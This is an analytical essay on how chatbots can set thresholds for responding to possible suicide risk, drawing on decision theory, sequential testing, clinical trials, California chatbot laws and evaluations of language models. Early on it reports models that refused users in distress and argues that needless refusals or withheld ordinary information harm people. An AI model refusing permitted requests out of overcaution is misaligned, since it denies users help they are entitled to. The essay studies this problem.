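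A protocol written by clinicians on the team worked far better when added to the prompt. It covered how to acknowledge what the person had said, how to ask about immediate safety and when to bring in other support. With the protocol and no labels, the share of faulty replies fell significantly in 22 of 24 comparisons, and the models that had refused most often refused less. With both the protocol and the labels, the share fell in all 24, to between 1.9% and 3.3% on the Reddit posts. Most of the benefit came from the protocol, and telling the model that the person was suicidal added little.

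Another language model graded these replies, and the protocol and the checklist reflect similar ideas of good support, so the measured improvement may be larger than what a user would notice. All the posts were single messages, so the results don't cover what happens later in a conversation. The posts also came from collections about suicide and self-harm, so the results show little about how the protocol would treat someone flagged by mistake. The protocol does include a level for ordinary distress, which calls for sympathy and no crisis referral. If that level works as intended, the user with the deadline would get a kind word about work and an answer about the painkiller, and a false alarm would do almost no harm.

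## Setting the threshold for each response

Each response needs its own action threshold, and a short calculation shows where to set it.

### Deriving the action threshold

Let *p* be the probability that one particular user is at risk, given what that user has written. Responding to a true case brings a net benefit B, which is also what a miss gives up. Responding to a non-case does a net harm C, measured in the same unit. Across many users with the same *p*, responding does more good than harm if:

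*p* × B > (1 − *p*) × C

The two sides are equal at the action threshold, *p*∗:

*p*∗ = C / (B + C)

If one miss is as bad as 99 false alarms, B is 99 times C and the threshold is 1%. The threshold depends only on the ratio of B to C, so whoever sets it only has to decide how many needless responses they would accept to avoid one miss.

The formula can also be used to work out from a threshold how heavily each kind of error is being weighted. A company that alerts a parent only when risk is more likely than not is implicitly treating a needless alert and a missed one as equally bad.

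The threshold is the lowest score at which a person gets a response, and most people who get one score well above it. The invented figures below group a million users by calibrated score, using OpenAI's base rate of 0.15%.

| Probability of risk | Users | True cases | Share at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | 1,000 | 800 | 80% |
| 5–50% | 2,000 | 200 | 10% |
| 1–5% | 8,000 | 112 | 1.4% |
| Below 1% | 989,000 | 388 | 0.04% |

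With a threshold of 1%, the system responds to 11,000 users, of whom 1,112 are at risk, so its PPV is about 10%. If the system lowered its threshold until the PPV was 1%, it could flag up to 150,000 users, and fewer than 0.3% of those it added would be at risk. By the company's valuation, responding to the added users would do more harm than good, so a PPV ten times the threshold is not a reason to flag many more people.

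### The criterion in signal detection theory

Psychologists have an equivalent rule. Signal detection theory, which grew partly out of work on radar, separates how well an observer can tell a signal from noise from how readily the observer reports one. The second is the observer's criterion. David Green and John Swets set out the theory in *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics* (1966), where the best criterion is a likelihood ratio. If *p*₀ is the base rate, the evidence must have a likelihood ratio of at least:

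((1 − *p*₀) / *p*₀) × (C / B)

If one miss is as bad as 99 false alarms, a response is justified once the probability of risk reaches 1%. For ChatGPT's weekly users, reaching that threshold takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 6.7. In a clinic where 5% of patients are at risk, the required ratio is only 0.19 because the base rate is already above 1%, so staff should respond to everyone except patients whose answers point clearly away from risk.

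Rewriting a detector's prompt so that it flags weaker signs of crisis mostly lowers its threshold. The model may be no better at distinguishing users in crisis from other users.

### Comparing two detectors

Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin used the action threshold to compare prediction models in *Decision Curve Analysis* (2006). They gave each model a net benefit, counted in true alarms:

net benefit = true alarms − false alarms × *p*∗ / (1 − *p*∗)

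The last fraction equals C / B, so each false alarm cancels a small part of a true alarm. To draw the decision curve, Vickers and Elkin divide the result by the number of people tested and plot it for a range of thresholds.

The table below compares the two hypothetical detectors from earlier. The sensitive one catches 90% of cases with a specificity of 99%, and the strict one catches 50% with a specificity of 99.9%. The figures in the table are net true alarms per million weekly users, and responding to nobody would score zero.

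| Action threshold | Respond to everyone | Sensitive detector | Strict detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1,400 | 1,349 | 750 |
| 1% | −8,586 | 1,249 | 740 |
| 10% | −109,444 | 241 | 639 |
| 50% | −997,000 | −8,635 | −249 |

The sensitive detector is better for responses with a threshold below about 6%, and the strict one is better for responses above that. If a response has almost no downside, giving it to everyone is better than using either detector. If a response requires at least a 50% chance of a crisis, neither detector should trigger it on its own, because fewer than half of each detector's alarms are true. A company that reports only one accuracy figure for its detector doesn't show which responses the detector is fit for.

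### What a response achieves

B is easy to overstate. A true case may involve a life, but a response is worth only as much as the danger it removes:

B = fall in the probability of harm × badness of the harm − burden on the person

A response that changes nothing has no benefit, however much a life is worth. A response that leaves a person in crisis feeling abandoned may do harm, and then no probability of risk would justify it. Suppose designers set a threshold of 0.1% for a response and later learn that it helps people in crisis only a fiftieth as much as they had assumed. If the response still annoys everyone else as much as before, the threshold should rise to almost 5%.

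The most useful evidence on what works comes from hospital emergency departments. The ED-SAFE study (Miller, Camargo and colleagues, *Suicide Prevention in an Emergency Department Population*, 2017) followed 1,376 adults with recent suicidal thoughts or a recent attempt at eight American hospitals. Staff in each department first gave their usual care, then screened every patient for suicide risk, and finally added an intervention to the screening. The intervention included a further risk assessment, a safety plan and phone calls over the following year.

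Within a year, 23% of participants in the usual-care phase attempted suicide, compared with 22% in the screening phase and 18% in the intervention phase. Screening alone made no significant difference, so identifying more people at risk apparently did little until staff could offer them more. With the full package, about one fewer person attempted suicide for every 20 treated. Every site went through the phases in the same order, so other changes over time may explain part of the drop.

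A patient and a clinician usually write a safety plan together. It lists the patient's warning signs, ways of coping, supportive people and emergency contacts, along with steps to make the means of suicide harder to reach. *Comparison of the Safety Planning Intervention With Follow-up vs Usual Care* (Stanley, Brown and colleagues, 2018) compared safety plans plus follow-up calls with usual care among 1,640 patients in emergency departments for American veterans. Over six months, 3.0% of those who got the plan and the calls showed suicidal behaviour, compared with 5.3% of those who got usual care. The hospitals were not assigned at random, so their patients may have differed in other ways.

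The results for follow-up contact are less consistent. *Effectiveness of brief intervention and contact for suicide attempters* (Fleischmann, Bertolote and colleagues, 2008) reports a randomised trial in five low- and middle-income countries. One group of people who had attempted suicide got an hour-long information session and nine calls or visits over 18 months. In that time 0.2% of them died by suicide, compared with 2.2% of those who got usual care. *Letters, green cards, telephone calls and postcards* (Milner, Carter and colleagues, 2015) pooled trials of letters, postcards, calls and crisis cards and found no significant fall in the share of people who harmed themselves again or died by suicide, although the number of repeat episodes per person did fall.

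All these interventions depend on people who plan with the patient or stay in touch for months. A banner with a helpline number offers much less. Saltz and Leibowicz point out that a referral such as "call 988" is not a safety plan. They also cite research on adolescents with depression and anxiety in which "warm handoffs" worked significantly better than electronic referrals. In a warm handoff, a provider directly connects the patient to the next source of care.

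The closest test of a banner comes from Koko, a peer-support app. In a randomised trial published in 2019, Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock used a classifier to find users in crisis and gave all of them referrals to crisis services. Only 22% said they were very likely to use the referrals, and many others said they just wanted to chat. Half of the users also got a short automated exchange about what was putting them off. Fewer than half of all users answered a follow-up hours later, and among them, those who had the exchange were 23% more likely to have used a crisis service. The trial did not measure suicide attempts. Because every user got referrals, it shows that the wording around a helpline number matters but cannot show what effect giving the number has.

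Evidence on the helplines has a similar gap. Gould, Kalafat and colleagues (2007) assessed 1,085 suicidal callers to American crisis lines and found that their intent to die fell during the call, but the study had no comparison group. In Lines for Life's *Governor Highlights Oregon Law Requiring AI Companion Apps to Connect Teens* (2026), the head of that crisis service cites a newer study of the national launch of 988 as evidence that connecting people to the line reduces suicide risk. Even if connecting people does reduce risk, a study of a national launch can't show how many people call because a chatbot displayed the number.

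A weak response can still be worthwhile if it takes up little of people's time. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 100 people at risk calls a helpline because of a banner, and that one such call in 20 prevents a suicide attempt. The company would then have to show 2,000 correct banners to prevent one attempt. If there were 22 false alarms for every correct banner, it would also show 44,000 banners to people who were not at risk. At three seconds each, reading those would take about 37 hours in total, and few people would think that too much time to prevent a suicide attempt. The same benefit could not justify a response that took an hour of each wrongly flagged person's time.

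### A graded response

Because the responses differ in both B and C, each needs its own threshold. The table below gives threshold values for the probability that a message comes from someone at serious risk. These values are illustrative and are not recommendations.

| Response | False alarms as bad as one miss | Action threshold | Main harm to a non-case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gentle question | 999 | 0.1% | A moment's awkwardness |
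| A helpline or other resource | 199 | 0.5% | Irritation, and learning to skip it |
| Withholding dangerous detail | 49 | 2% | Loss of information with a legitimate use |
| Human review | 19 | 5% | A stranger reads a private conversation |
| Notifying someone | 3 | 25% | Exposure, conflict, loss of trust |

For the user who wrote that a deadline "makes me want to die", we assumed, for illustration, a one in 500 chance that the remark reflects serious risk. That 0.2% chance is high enough to justify a gentle question, which could also add evidence, but too low to justify any of the other responses. If the probability is still 0.2% when the user asks about painkillers forty turns later, the model should give the ordinary dosing interval.

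That answer also depends on what the model would withhold. Knowing a dosing interval protects nearly everyone who asks for it, so withholding it does more harm than withholding a detail with few ordinary uses. A developer might set the threshold for such a detail far below 2%, or withhold it from everyone. A single rule for "medication information" would cover requests with very different values of C.

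Each response should also earn its place over the milder one below it. Suppose a helpline number has a B of 10 and a C of 0.05, while notifying a friend and giving the number together have a B of 40 and a C of 10. Compared with doing nothing, notifying has a threshold of 10 / 50, or 20%. But the user would already have the helpline number, so the relevant comparison is the extra benefit of 30 with the extra harm of 9.95:

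*p*∗ = 9.95 / (30 + 9.95) ≈ 25%

The more the mild response achieves by itself, the higher the threshold for going further.

Sending the police would belong above the last row. Some people avoid helplines because they fear an involuntary psychiatric hold, and Saltz and Leibowicz report that emergency interventions are especially fraught for minorities at higher risk of police violence. Sending the police can therefore hurt people in crisis as well as people who aren't, which lowers B and raises C. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police because conversations with ChatGPT are so private.

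### Checking before notifying

A system can use a sensitive first test to find possible cases and a more specific second test to decide which of them get the intrusive response. Only people flagged by both tests bear the full harm of that response, so the first threshold can be low.

OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature, launched in May 2026, lets an adult user name one other adult, who has a week to accept. If automated monitoring finds signs of a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways for the user to start a conversation with them first. Trained reviewers then read the case, and ChatGPT notifies the contact only if the reviewers judge that the concern may be serious. OpenAI aims to finish each review in under an hour.

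Per million users, the sensitive detector raises 1,350 true alarms and 9,985 false ones. Suppose reviewers confirm 90% of the true alarms and wrongly confirm 9% of the false ones, which gives their judgement the same likelihood ratio of 10 as in the earlier example of a second check. As in that example, 57% of the notices would be right, well above the illustrative threshold of 25%. But the system would now miss 285 people at risk instead of 150, because a case has to pass both tests:

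overall sensitivity = 0.90 × 0.90 = 81%

In those 135 extra missed cases, the user would still see the resources that ChatGPT shows without review. A second test therefore does less harm when it controls only the most intrusive response.

The first stage can still do harm. According to OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, every user whose conversation goes to a reviewer gets the warning, so a person flagged by mistake learns that a stranger may read the chat and that a friend may hear of it. In the example, about 9,000 people would get the warning without their friend being notified. But the warning also lets a person in danger contact the friend directly, which may be the better outcome.

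Other parts of the design reduce C. The user chose the contact and can remove that person at any time. The notice includes no chat details. It states that suicide came up in a potentially concerning way and warns that the system may have misread the conversation. Consent probably lowers the threshold, since a person who sets up the feature accepts some risk of an unneeded notice. But the example's error rates are invented, and OpenAI's description of the feature gives no real ones. An hour can also be too long in an emergency, and OpenAI tells users that Trusted Contact is not a crisis service.

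A California bill, AB 1988, reverses the order of the two steps. As amended in April 2026, it would require operators of companion chatbots to pause a user's conversation after two "credible crisis expressions" within 72 hours and direct the user to 988, according to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026). The board recommended supporting the bill. Operators would have to judge each expression in context, not by keywords alone, and the account would stay suspended pending human review, according to the California Assembly's *AB 1988* (2026).

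Requiring two expressions should remove some false alarms. But the suspension starts before a human reviews the case, so everyone the system wrongly flags twice would lose the chatbot for a time. The suspension is meant to interrupt rumination and turn the user towards other help. If clinicians are right that cutting off a conversation can feel like abandonment, it may also harm the people the system correctly flags, and the review would come too late to prevent that.

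### Can any number of false alarms outweigh a death?

Some people will reject the whole calculation. They may say that a death is permanent, an unneeded banner is a nuisance, and no number of nuisances is as bad as a death. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon gives a well-known example of this intuition in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). A man is trapped under equipment in a television transmitter room, in great pain, while millions watch a football match. Scanlon argues that rescuers should interrupt the broadcast to free him, however many viewers there are.

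If no amount of harm to non-cases could outweigh a possible death, *p*∗ would be zero for any response that might prevent one. The system would then have to give that response to every user, since no user's risk is exactly zero. Some people might accept showing everyone a banner with a helpline number, but almost nobody would accept ChatGPT alerting a relative about every user.

Most misses also do not lead to a death, because most people who express suicidal thoughts do not die by suicide. Most responses would prevent only a small share of the deaths that do occur. In Scanlon's example, the rescuers know that the man is in pain and that stopping the broadcast will end it. When a detector flags a user, no one can be sure that the user is in danger or that a response will help. The benefit to weigh against the false alarms is therefore a small reduction in a person's risk, and people often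 accept small risks to their own lives for the sake of privacy or convenience.

False alarms may also lead to deaths if they teach users to hide remarks that would have brought help. Saltz and Leibowicz describe people who hide suicidal thoughts because they fear involuntary hospitalisation. Nobody has measured how often chatbots lead users to hide such thoughts, so we can't use this risk to decide where a threshold belongs. Still, because of it, a lower threshold won't necessarily save more lives.

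Another answer is to ask what users would choose for themselves before knowing whether they will ever be in crisis. Each would weigh a small chance of needing help against a larger chance of an unwanted response, so no one would have to add up harms across different people. Trusted Contact lets adults make roughly this choice. But people's risks differ, and someone who has never been suicidal might turn down a safeguard that another person badly needs. The objection therefore still gives some reason to put extra weight on those who stand to lose most, by choosing a larger B. This lowers the threshold, but not to zero.

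### What a miss costs the developer

So far B and C have meant benefits and harms to users. A company also has its own costs, which may lead it to a different threshold.

Lawsuits make misses more expensive. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counts eight complaints by state attorneys general and five by private plaintiffs over two days in October 2026. The states accuse OpenAI of making unfounded safety claims, citing examples such as ChatGPT assisting with suicide or failing to discourage it. None of the harms that Bernard and Hendrix list is an unneeded helpline message or a refusal to answer a harmless question. People who get these responses have little reason to sue, because each loses so little.

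Not every suit concerns a missed trigger. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* describes a father in Lebanon whose 15-year-old son died. He says conversations with ChatGPT led the boy to believe that someone of his character was bound to suffer. If he is right, a banner shown after one alarming message would not have addressed the problem.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) also makes one response a legal duty. A companion chatbot may not operate without a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, which must include referring users to a crisis service if they express suicidal thoughts, suicide or self-harm. Someone injured by a violation can sue for the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation, plus legal fees. The law has no matching penalty for an unnecessary referral.

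The effect on a company's threshold depends on how often misses lead to claims. Suppose an unneeded banner costs the company one cent in lost goodwill, and one missed referral in a thousand leads to a claim for the minimum of $1,000. A miss then costs $1 on average, and the company's threshold is about 1%. If the average claim is $1 million instead, a miss costs $1,000 on average and the threshold drops to 0.001%. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, which is 50 times that threshold, so the company would save money by attaching a banner to every message.

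These costs are invented, but they show how liability can push a company towards the response that is easiest to document. SB 243 requires a referral but not proof that it helps. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many referrals they issued. That number will rise if more users are in crisis or if an operator lowers its threshold, and you can't tell which from the total alone. The law does require operators to measure suicidal thoughts with "evidence-based methods", which could help if they publish their error rates.

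Commercial pressure can instead raise the threshold, because users who resent a crisis mode may cancel their subscriptions, human reviewers cost money, and without liability a company would lose little by missing a crisis. Liability may therefore correct a threshold that was too high, or push it too low. It is also unclear which products SB 243 covers. The law defines companion chatbots as systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes that makers of general-purpose chatbots may remain unsure whether this definition includes their products.

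A second California law, SB 1119, goes further for children. It became law on 10 September 2026 and is known as Adam's Law, after a teenager who died by suicide in 2025. According to the Office of Senator Steve Padilla's *A Victory for Children*, operators must notify a parent if there is a credible threat of imminent self-harm, or if they are aware that the child has harmed themselves. According to the California Legislature's *SB 1119* analysis, an earlier draft would have required notice within 12 hours of a "substantial risk" of harm if the parent's and child's accounts were linked. "Credible" and "imminent" suggest a higher threshold than "substantial risk", which fits because notifying a parent can damage a teenager's trust.

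Operators may be liable under a California law if they fail to act, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026). Late amendments narrowed when families can sue, according to a Politico report cited by Gizmodo, but families can still sue if an operator fails to refer a child to crisis services or notify a parent.

Because the duty to send notices depends on awareness, it could discourage operators from reviewing conversations closely. An operator that reviews more conversations will learn of more children who have harmed themselves, so it will have to send more notices and will face more claims when it fails to. The law's independent audits could reduce this incentive, provided the auditors search unflagged conversations for cases the operator missed.

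## Combining evidence across a conversation

A system compares the current probability of risk with its action threshold, and that probability changes as the user writes more. Under Bayes' rule, the odds after one piece of evidence become the prior odds for the next, so the likelihood ratios (LRs) multiply.

Suppose the odds that a user is in crisis start at 1 to 1,999, which matches OpenAI's base rate of 0.05% for messages. The user makes three remarks over an evening, and the table gives an invented likelihood ratio for each.

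| Remark | Likelihood ratio | Odds afterwards | Probability of risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 1 to 1,999 | 0.05% |
| "Nothing will ever get better" | 5 | 5 to 1,999 | 0.25% |
| "There's no point making plans" | 8 | 40 to 1,999 | 2% |
| "My friends would be better off without me" | 20 | 800 to 1,999 | 29% |

No single remark would bring the probability to 1%. Together they take it past 25%, the illustrative threshold for notifying someone.

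### When two cues are really one

Multiplying the cues' likelihood ratios is only correct if the cues are independent both among people at risk and among people who are not. But someone who thinks nothing will get better is likely to see no point in making plans, whether or not they are suicidal.

Suppose 40% of users at risk and 5% of other users say there is no point making plans, which gives a ratio of 8. Among users who have already said that nothing will get better, the shares might be 60% and 40%, so the remark about plans multiplies the odds by only 60 / 40, or 1.5. The final odds are then 150 to 1,999, a probability of about 7%. A system that still used the ratio of 8 would estimate the probability at 29% and notify someone's friend, and about 13 of every 14 such notices would be false alarms.

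Repetition makes the error larger. If a user expresses the same hopelessness in five ways and the system counts each as independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 5, its estimated probability of a crisis rises to 61%. The first remark justifies an estimate of only 0.25%, and the other four add little.

Developers can reduce double-counting by grouping similar cues and counting only the strongest in each group. They can also train a detector on whole labelled conversations, so that it learns how strongly different combinations of cues indicate a crisis, but this requires many examples of real crises.

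In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly such signals cluster, though in chatbots' replies, not users' messages. They looked for behaviours such as claiming to have emotions or encouraging attachment in 705 conversations from a study of delusions. After a reply with a given behaviour, the next reply was 3.6 to 7.3 times as likely as the average reply to show it. Some of this clustering is useful because it separates worrying conversations from ordinary ones. But a system that multiplied the flags as if they were independent would count much of the same evidence twice.

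### Wald's test: act, dismiss or wait

A system that reads a conversation as it unfolds also has to decide when it has seen enough. The statistician Abraham Wald worked out a rule for this during the Second World War, to inspect goods with as few samples as possible. His sequential probability ratio test works as follows:

1. Start a running ratio at 1.
2. After each turn, multiply it by that turn's likelihood ratio.
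3. If the ratio reaches an upper boundary, *A*, stop and conclude that risk is present. If it falls to a lower boundary, *B*, stop and conclude that risk is absent. Otherwise, wait for the next turn.

The boundaries depend on the error rates the designer will accept. If α is the share of non-cases that the test may flag and β is the share of true cases it may miss:

*A* ≈ (1 − β) / α and *B* ≈ β / (1 − α)

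Starting from odds of 1 to 1,999, the running ratio has to reach about 666 for the probability to be 25%. With a miss rate of 10%, that upper boundary corresponds to a false positive rate of about 0.14%, and the lower boundary is about 0.1. If the three remarks are independent, their ratios multiply to 800, which crosses the upper boundary. With the overlap, the product is 150, so the system should keep waiting.

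Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average than the sequential probability ratio test. The proof assumes that the observations are independent, that the designer knows their likelihood ratios, and that the same hypothesis is true throughout.

These assumptions can fail badly on quiet turns. Suppose a user at risk shows a cue in 10% of turns and any other user in 0.5%. A turn with a cue then has a ratio of 20, and a turn without one has a ratio of 0.9 / 0.995, or about 0.90. After 23 quiet turns, the running ratio reaches the lower boundary and the test classifies the user as safe. But a person absorbed in a spreadsheet has little occasion to mention despair, so the forty turns of office talk after the deadline remark should not count as forty separate signs of safety, and their ratios should be much closer to 1.

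A user who was safe at the start of a conversation may be in danger by the end, and a test that has already stopped would not detect the change.

### CUSUM: risk that begins partway through

The British statistician E. S. Page published the cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, in 1954 for factory processes that work well and then go wrong. It adds up the logarithms of the likelihood ratios and resets the sum to zero whenever it would turn negative:

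*S*ₙ = max(0, *S*ₙ₋₁ + ln LRₙ)

The alarm sounds when *S* reaches a threshold *h*. Because the sum cannot go below zero, quiet turns do not offset later evidence.

Suppose forty quiet turns come before the three remarks, and the remarks are independent. An ordinary running sum would fall to −4.0 and then rise to 2.7, which gives a probability of 0.7%. The CUSUM would stay at zero during the quiet turns and then rise to 6.7, past a threshold of 6.5. One plain statement of intent with a likelihood ratio of 1,000 would pass the threshold immediately.

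A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but a longer delay. Gary Lorden showed in 1971 that the average number of turns between false alarms is at least *e*^*h*. Once risk has begun, the average delay is roughly *h* divided by the average ln LR per turn, which is about 0.21 with the invented cue rates above.

| Threshold *h* | Average turns between false alarms, at least | Average turns from onset to alarm, roughly |
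|---|---|---|
| 4.2 | 67 | 20 |
| 6.5 | 665 | 31 |
| 8.8 | 6,600 | 42 |

Each tenfold reduction in false alarms adds about 11 turns of delay, and many conversations end before turn 31. Clearer cues would shorten the delay without adding false alarms, which is one reason to ask the user a question.

CUSUM assumes that risk begins once and then continues, but people can move in and out of crisis. It also assumes that the evidence changes only when the risk does. But if a user turns from a spreadsheet to a news story about a suicide, the words can change just as abruptly without any change in the user's risk.

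### Scoring delay on social media

Researchers have studied the choice between acting and waiting in eRisk, a series of shared tasks in which teams test their systems on the same Reddit posts. In the early tasks, according to *t-SS3* (2019), the organisers divided each user's history into ten chunks. After each chunk, a system could label the user as depressed or wait for the next one. Systems typically update a probability as posts arrive and raise an alert when it passes a threshold, which resembles Wald's test without the lower boundary. *Psychiatric Scale Guided Risky Post Screening for Early Detection of Depression* (2022) notes that developers can tune the threshold to control the delay.

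The tasks score systems with the Early Risk Detection Error (ERDE), which gives each decision a cost. A miss costs 1 and a correct decision not to flag costs nothing. A correct flag after *k* posts costs:

1 − 1 / (1 + *e*^(*k* − *o*))

Here *o* acts as a deadline. With a deadline of five posts, a correct flag receives a penalty of 0.05 after two posts, 0.5 after five and 0.95 after eight. With a deadline of fifty, a flag after eight posts receives almost no penalty. A very late detection counts as a miss because delay can have serious consequences for a person at risk, as *Detecting Early Onset of Depression from Social Media Text* (2020) explains.

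The penalty for a false alarm matters more when cases are rare. *A Text Classification Framework for Simple and Effective Early Depression Detection* (2019) reports that the pilot task set this penalty at about 0.13, the share of test users who were depressed (52 of 401), so a miss was about as bad as eight false alarms. Applying the same rule to OpenAI's base rate for users would give a penalty of 0.0015, and the threshold for acting would be a probability of about 0.15%. Flagging every user would then score about as well as flagging nobody.

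A later measure, latency-weighted F1, avoids this problem. F1 combines the PPV with the sensitivity, so many false alarms lower it. According to *An End-to-End Set Transformer for User-Level Classification of Depression and Gambling Disorder* (2022), the measure also accounts for the median number of posts a system reads before it correctly flags a user. The median can stay low even when the system finds a few people far too late.

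### What language models do with scattered cues

If a user's state stays the same, Bayes' rule gives the same answer whether five signs arrive in one message or over an hour. Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, tested whether models treat the two cases alike. They wrote a 21-turn conversation about everyday tasks and added five signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse, either all in the last message or one every fifth turn. Community mental health support workers set the minimum reply they would expect, which ranged from gently suggesting support to putting the task aside.

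| Model | Met the standard, signs together | Met the standard, signs scattered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% |

The support workers barely distinguished between the two versions. Only one expected a weaker reply to scattered signs, and in only one of the nine scenarios.

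GPT-5.5 suggested at least some support in 71% of the scattered conversations, but the standard was demanding, and the support workers usually wanted more. Peart and colleagues also graded only the last reply, so a model that had suggested help at turn 11 got no credit. They included no conversations in which small complaints turned out not to be serious, so Claude Opus 5 may have combined the evidence well, or it may react strongly to any sign of distress.

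Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) did check for false alarms in *Context presentation and native conversation structure in large language model responses*. They tested ChatGPT, Gemini and the Chinese chatbot Doubao on eight five-turn conversations with rising suicide risk and four with severe distress but no suicide risk. The chatbots saw either only the latest message, all the user's messages so far in one prompt, or an ordinary conversation that included their own replies.

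| | Latest message alone | All messages in one prompt | Ordinary conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriate help in time | 42% | 88% | 50% |
| Recognised real suicide risk | 65% | 85% | 71% |
| Asked directly about safety when needed | 48% | 73% | 56% |
| Saw suicide risk where there was none | 12% | 22% | 18% |

In the ordinary conversations, the models had the same information as in the combined prompt but often failed to use it. The combined prompt also included an instruction to consider everything the user had said, which may explain part of the difference. The difference was very large for Doubao and absent for ChatGPT.

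The combined prompt also increased false alarms. The likelihood ratio, which is the rate of recognising real risk divided by the rate of seeing risk where there was none, was about 5.6 for the latest message alone and 3.9 for the combined prompt. On these figures, the combined prompt made the models more likely to flag risk but no better at telling conversations with real risk from those without it. The comparison is rough because it rests on only four control conversations and the two rates cover slightly different turns.

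Models can also miss a single clear statement deep in a conversation. In *Conversational trajectory degrades large language model detection of suicidal ideation*, Kalinich, Luccarelli and colleagues (2026) inserted statements with and without suicidal thoughts into transcripts, up to 200 speaker turns deep. The accuracy of the 49 models declined with depth, while that of eight clinicians did not. Even at 200 turns, however, eight of the nine proprietary models were more accurate than the clinicians. In therapy transcripts, repeating the instructions restored most of the lost accuracy in the leading models.

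A developer could keep a running note of what the user has disclosed and show it to the model at every turn. Peart and colleagues suggest testing this, and OpenAI's safety summaries carry similar notes between chats. A good note would record that the user has expressed hopelessness, but not how many times.

### Explanations that more cues cannot rule out

Some users write about suicide because they are working on a novel, doing research or worrying about a friend. Suppose 100,000 conversations include 50 with a user at risk and 100 with a novelist whose character is suicidal, and that both groups use the same words equally often. More cues can rule out nearly everyone else, but they can't separate the novelists from the users at risk. The probability of risk will approach 50 / 150, or 33%, and never exceed it.

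A system that multiplies fixed likelihood ratios would fail to account for this ceiling. The first dark remark is strong evidence because novelists are a tiny part of the group not at risk. But among people in that group who have made several such remarks, nearly all are novelists, so another dark remark adds almost no evidence.

Detectors can misread fiction in this way. Akpinar and colleagues used a language model to judge replies from the companion chatbot Replika, and it flagged 26.7% of them as claims to have a physical body. About 77% of the flagged replies contained role-play stage directions, compared with 25% of the others. The researchers could not tell how many flags were mistakes.

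### When a clarifying question is worth asking

A chatbot can ask a question to get evidence that it would not get by waiting. Suppose it asks users directly about thoughts of suicide, and 50% of those at risk say yes, compared with 0.5% of the others. A yes then has a likelihood ratio of 100, and a no has one of 0.5 / 0.995, or about 0.5.

| Probability before asking | After a yes | After a no |
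|---|---|---|
| 0.2% (the deadline remark) | 17% | 0.1% |
| 7% (three overlapping remarks) | 88% | 4% |
| 29% (three independent remarks) | 98% | 17% |

When a user is asked about suicidal thoughts, a "no" changes the probability that they are at risk much less than a "yes" does, because many people at risk do not disclose such thoughts. In the studies that McHugh and colleagues pooled, most of the people who died by suicide had not expressed suicidal thoughts, though some may have developed them later.

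As evidence, a question is only useful if an answer could change the response. With a threshold of 25% for notifying someone, even a yes would not justify a notice about the user with the deadline, but it would justify human review, for which the illustrative threshold was 5%. For the user at 7%, a yes would justify a notice. If the system would otherwise do nothing, the expected gain from asking is:

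gain = *p* × *s* × B − (1 − *p*) × *f* × C

Here *s* is the share of users at risk who say yes, and *f* is the share of others who do. In the earlier illustration, a missed notice was as bad as three needless ones, so *B* is 3 and *C* is 1. At 7%, the gain is about 0.1, so the question is worth asking unless it bothers the user more than a tenth as much as a needless notice would.

At 29%, the system would already notify someone, but if the user answered no, the probability would fall below the threshold. Asking would prevent almost all needless notices but also cancel half of the needed ones. If a user has already described a plan, neither answer should delay help, though asking about immediate safety can still show what kind of help the person needs.

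Liu and colleagues found that chatbots often don't ask. *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2025) reports early tests in which a judge model rated 34% of Claude Opus's conversations as neutral or a missed opportunity on this point. That figure is weak evidence, since the judge and the clinicians gave the same rating for such questions only 41% of the time.

### Does asking about suicide cause harm?

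Some doctors avoid asking about suicide because they fear it will put the idea into a patient's head. Dazzi, Gribble and colleagues (2014), in *Does asking about suicide and related behaviours induce suicidal ideation?*, cite a survey of 103 family doctors in England, a third of whom thought it could. None of the 13 papers in their review found a statistically significant rise in suicidal thoughts among people who were asked. In one randomised trial, researchers asked 1,172 high-school students about suicide and did not ask another 1,170. Two days later, the students who had been asked were no more distressed than the others.

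Dazzi and colleagues also suggest that asking about suicide may reduce suicidal thoughts. The evidence for that is weaker because several of the papers studied telephone counselling, follow-up calls or a school programme, which offer much more than a question.

Later reviews pooled the results statistically. DeCou and Schumann (2018), in *On the Iatrogenic Risk of Assessing Suicidality*, combined 13 articles and found no significant harm. Blades, Stritzke and colleagues (2018), in *The benefits and risks of asking research participants about suicide*, combined 18 studies and found a small fall in suicidal thoughts and lower odds of suicidal behaviour. Part of that fall comes from comparing the same people before and after, and people who feel unusually bad when a study begins often feel better later anyway. Polihronis, Cloutier and colleagues compared people who were asked about suicide with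 people who weren't and found no significant effect on suicidal behaviour, self-injury or distress, but they want more high-quality trials before drawing a firm conclusion. The reviews draw on overlapping literature, so their findings are not independent.

An average can also hide people who react badly. In *Examination of Acceptability, Feasibility, and Iatrogenic Effects of Ecological Momentary Assessment*, Kivelä, Fiß and colleagues (2023) questioned 82 people with current suicidal thoughts four times a day for three weeks. Their mood ratings showed no overall change, but 18% later said the questions had affected their suicidal thoughts, and 22% said their mood had worsened. People with more severe symptoms were more likely to report such effects.

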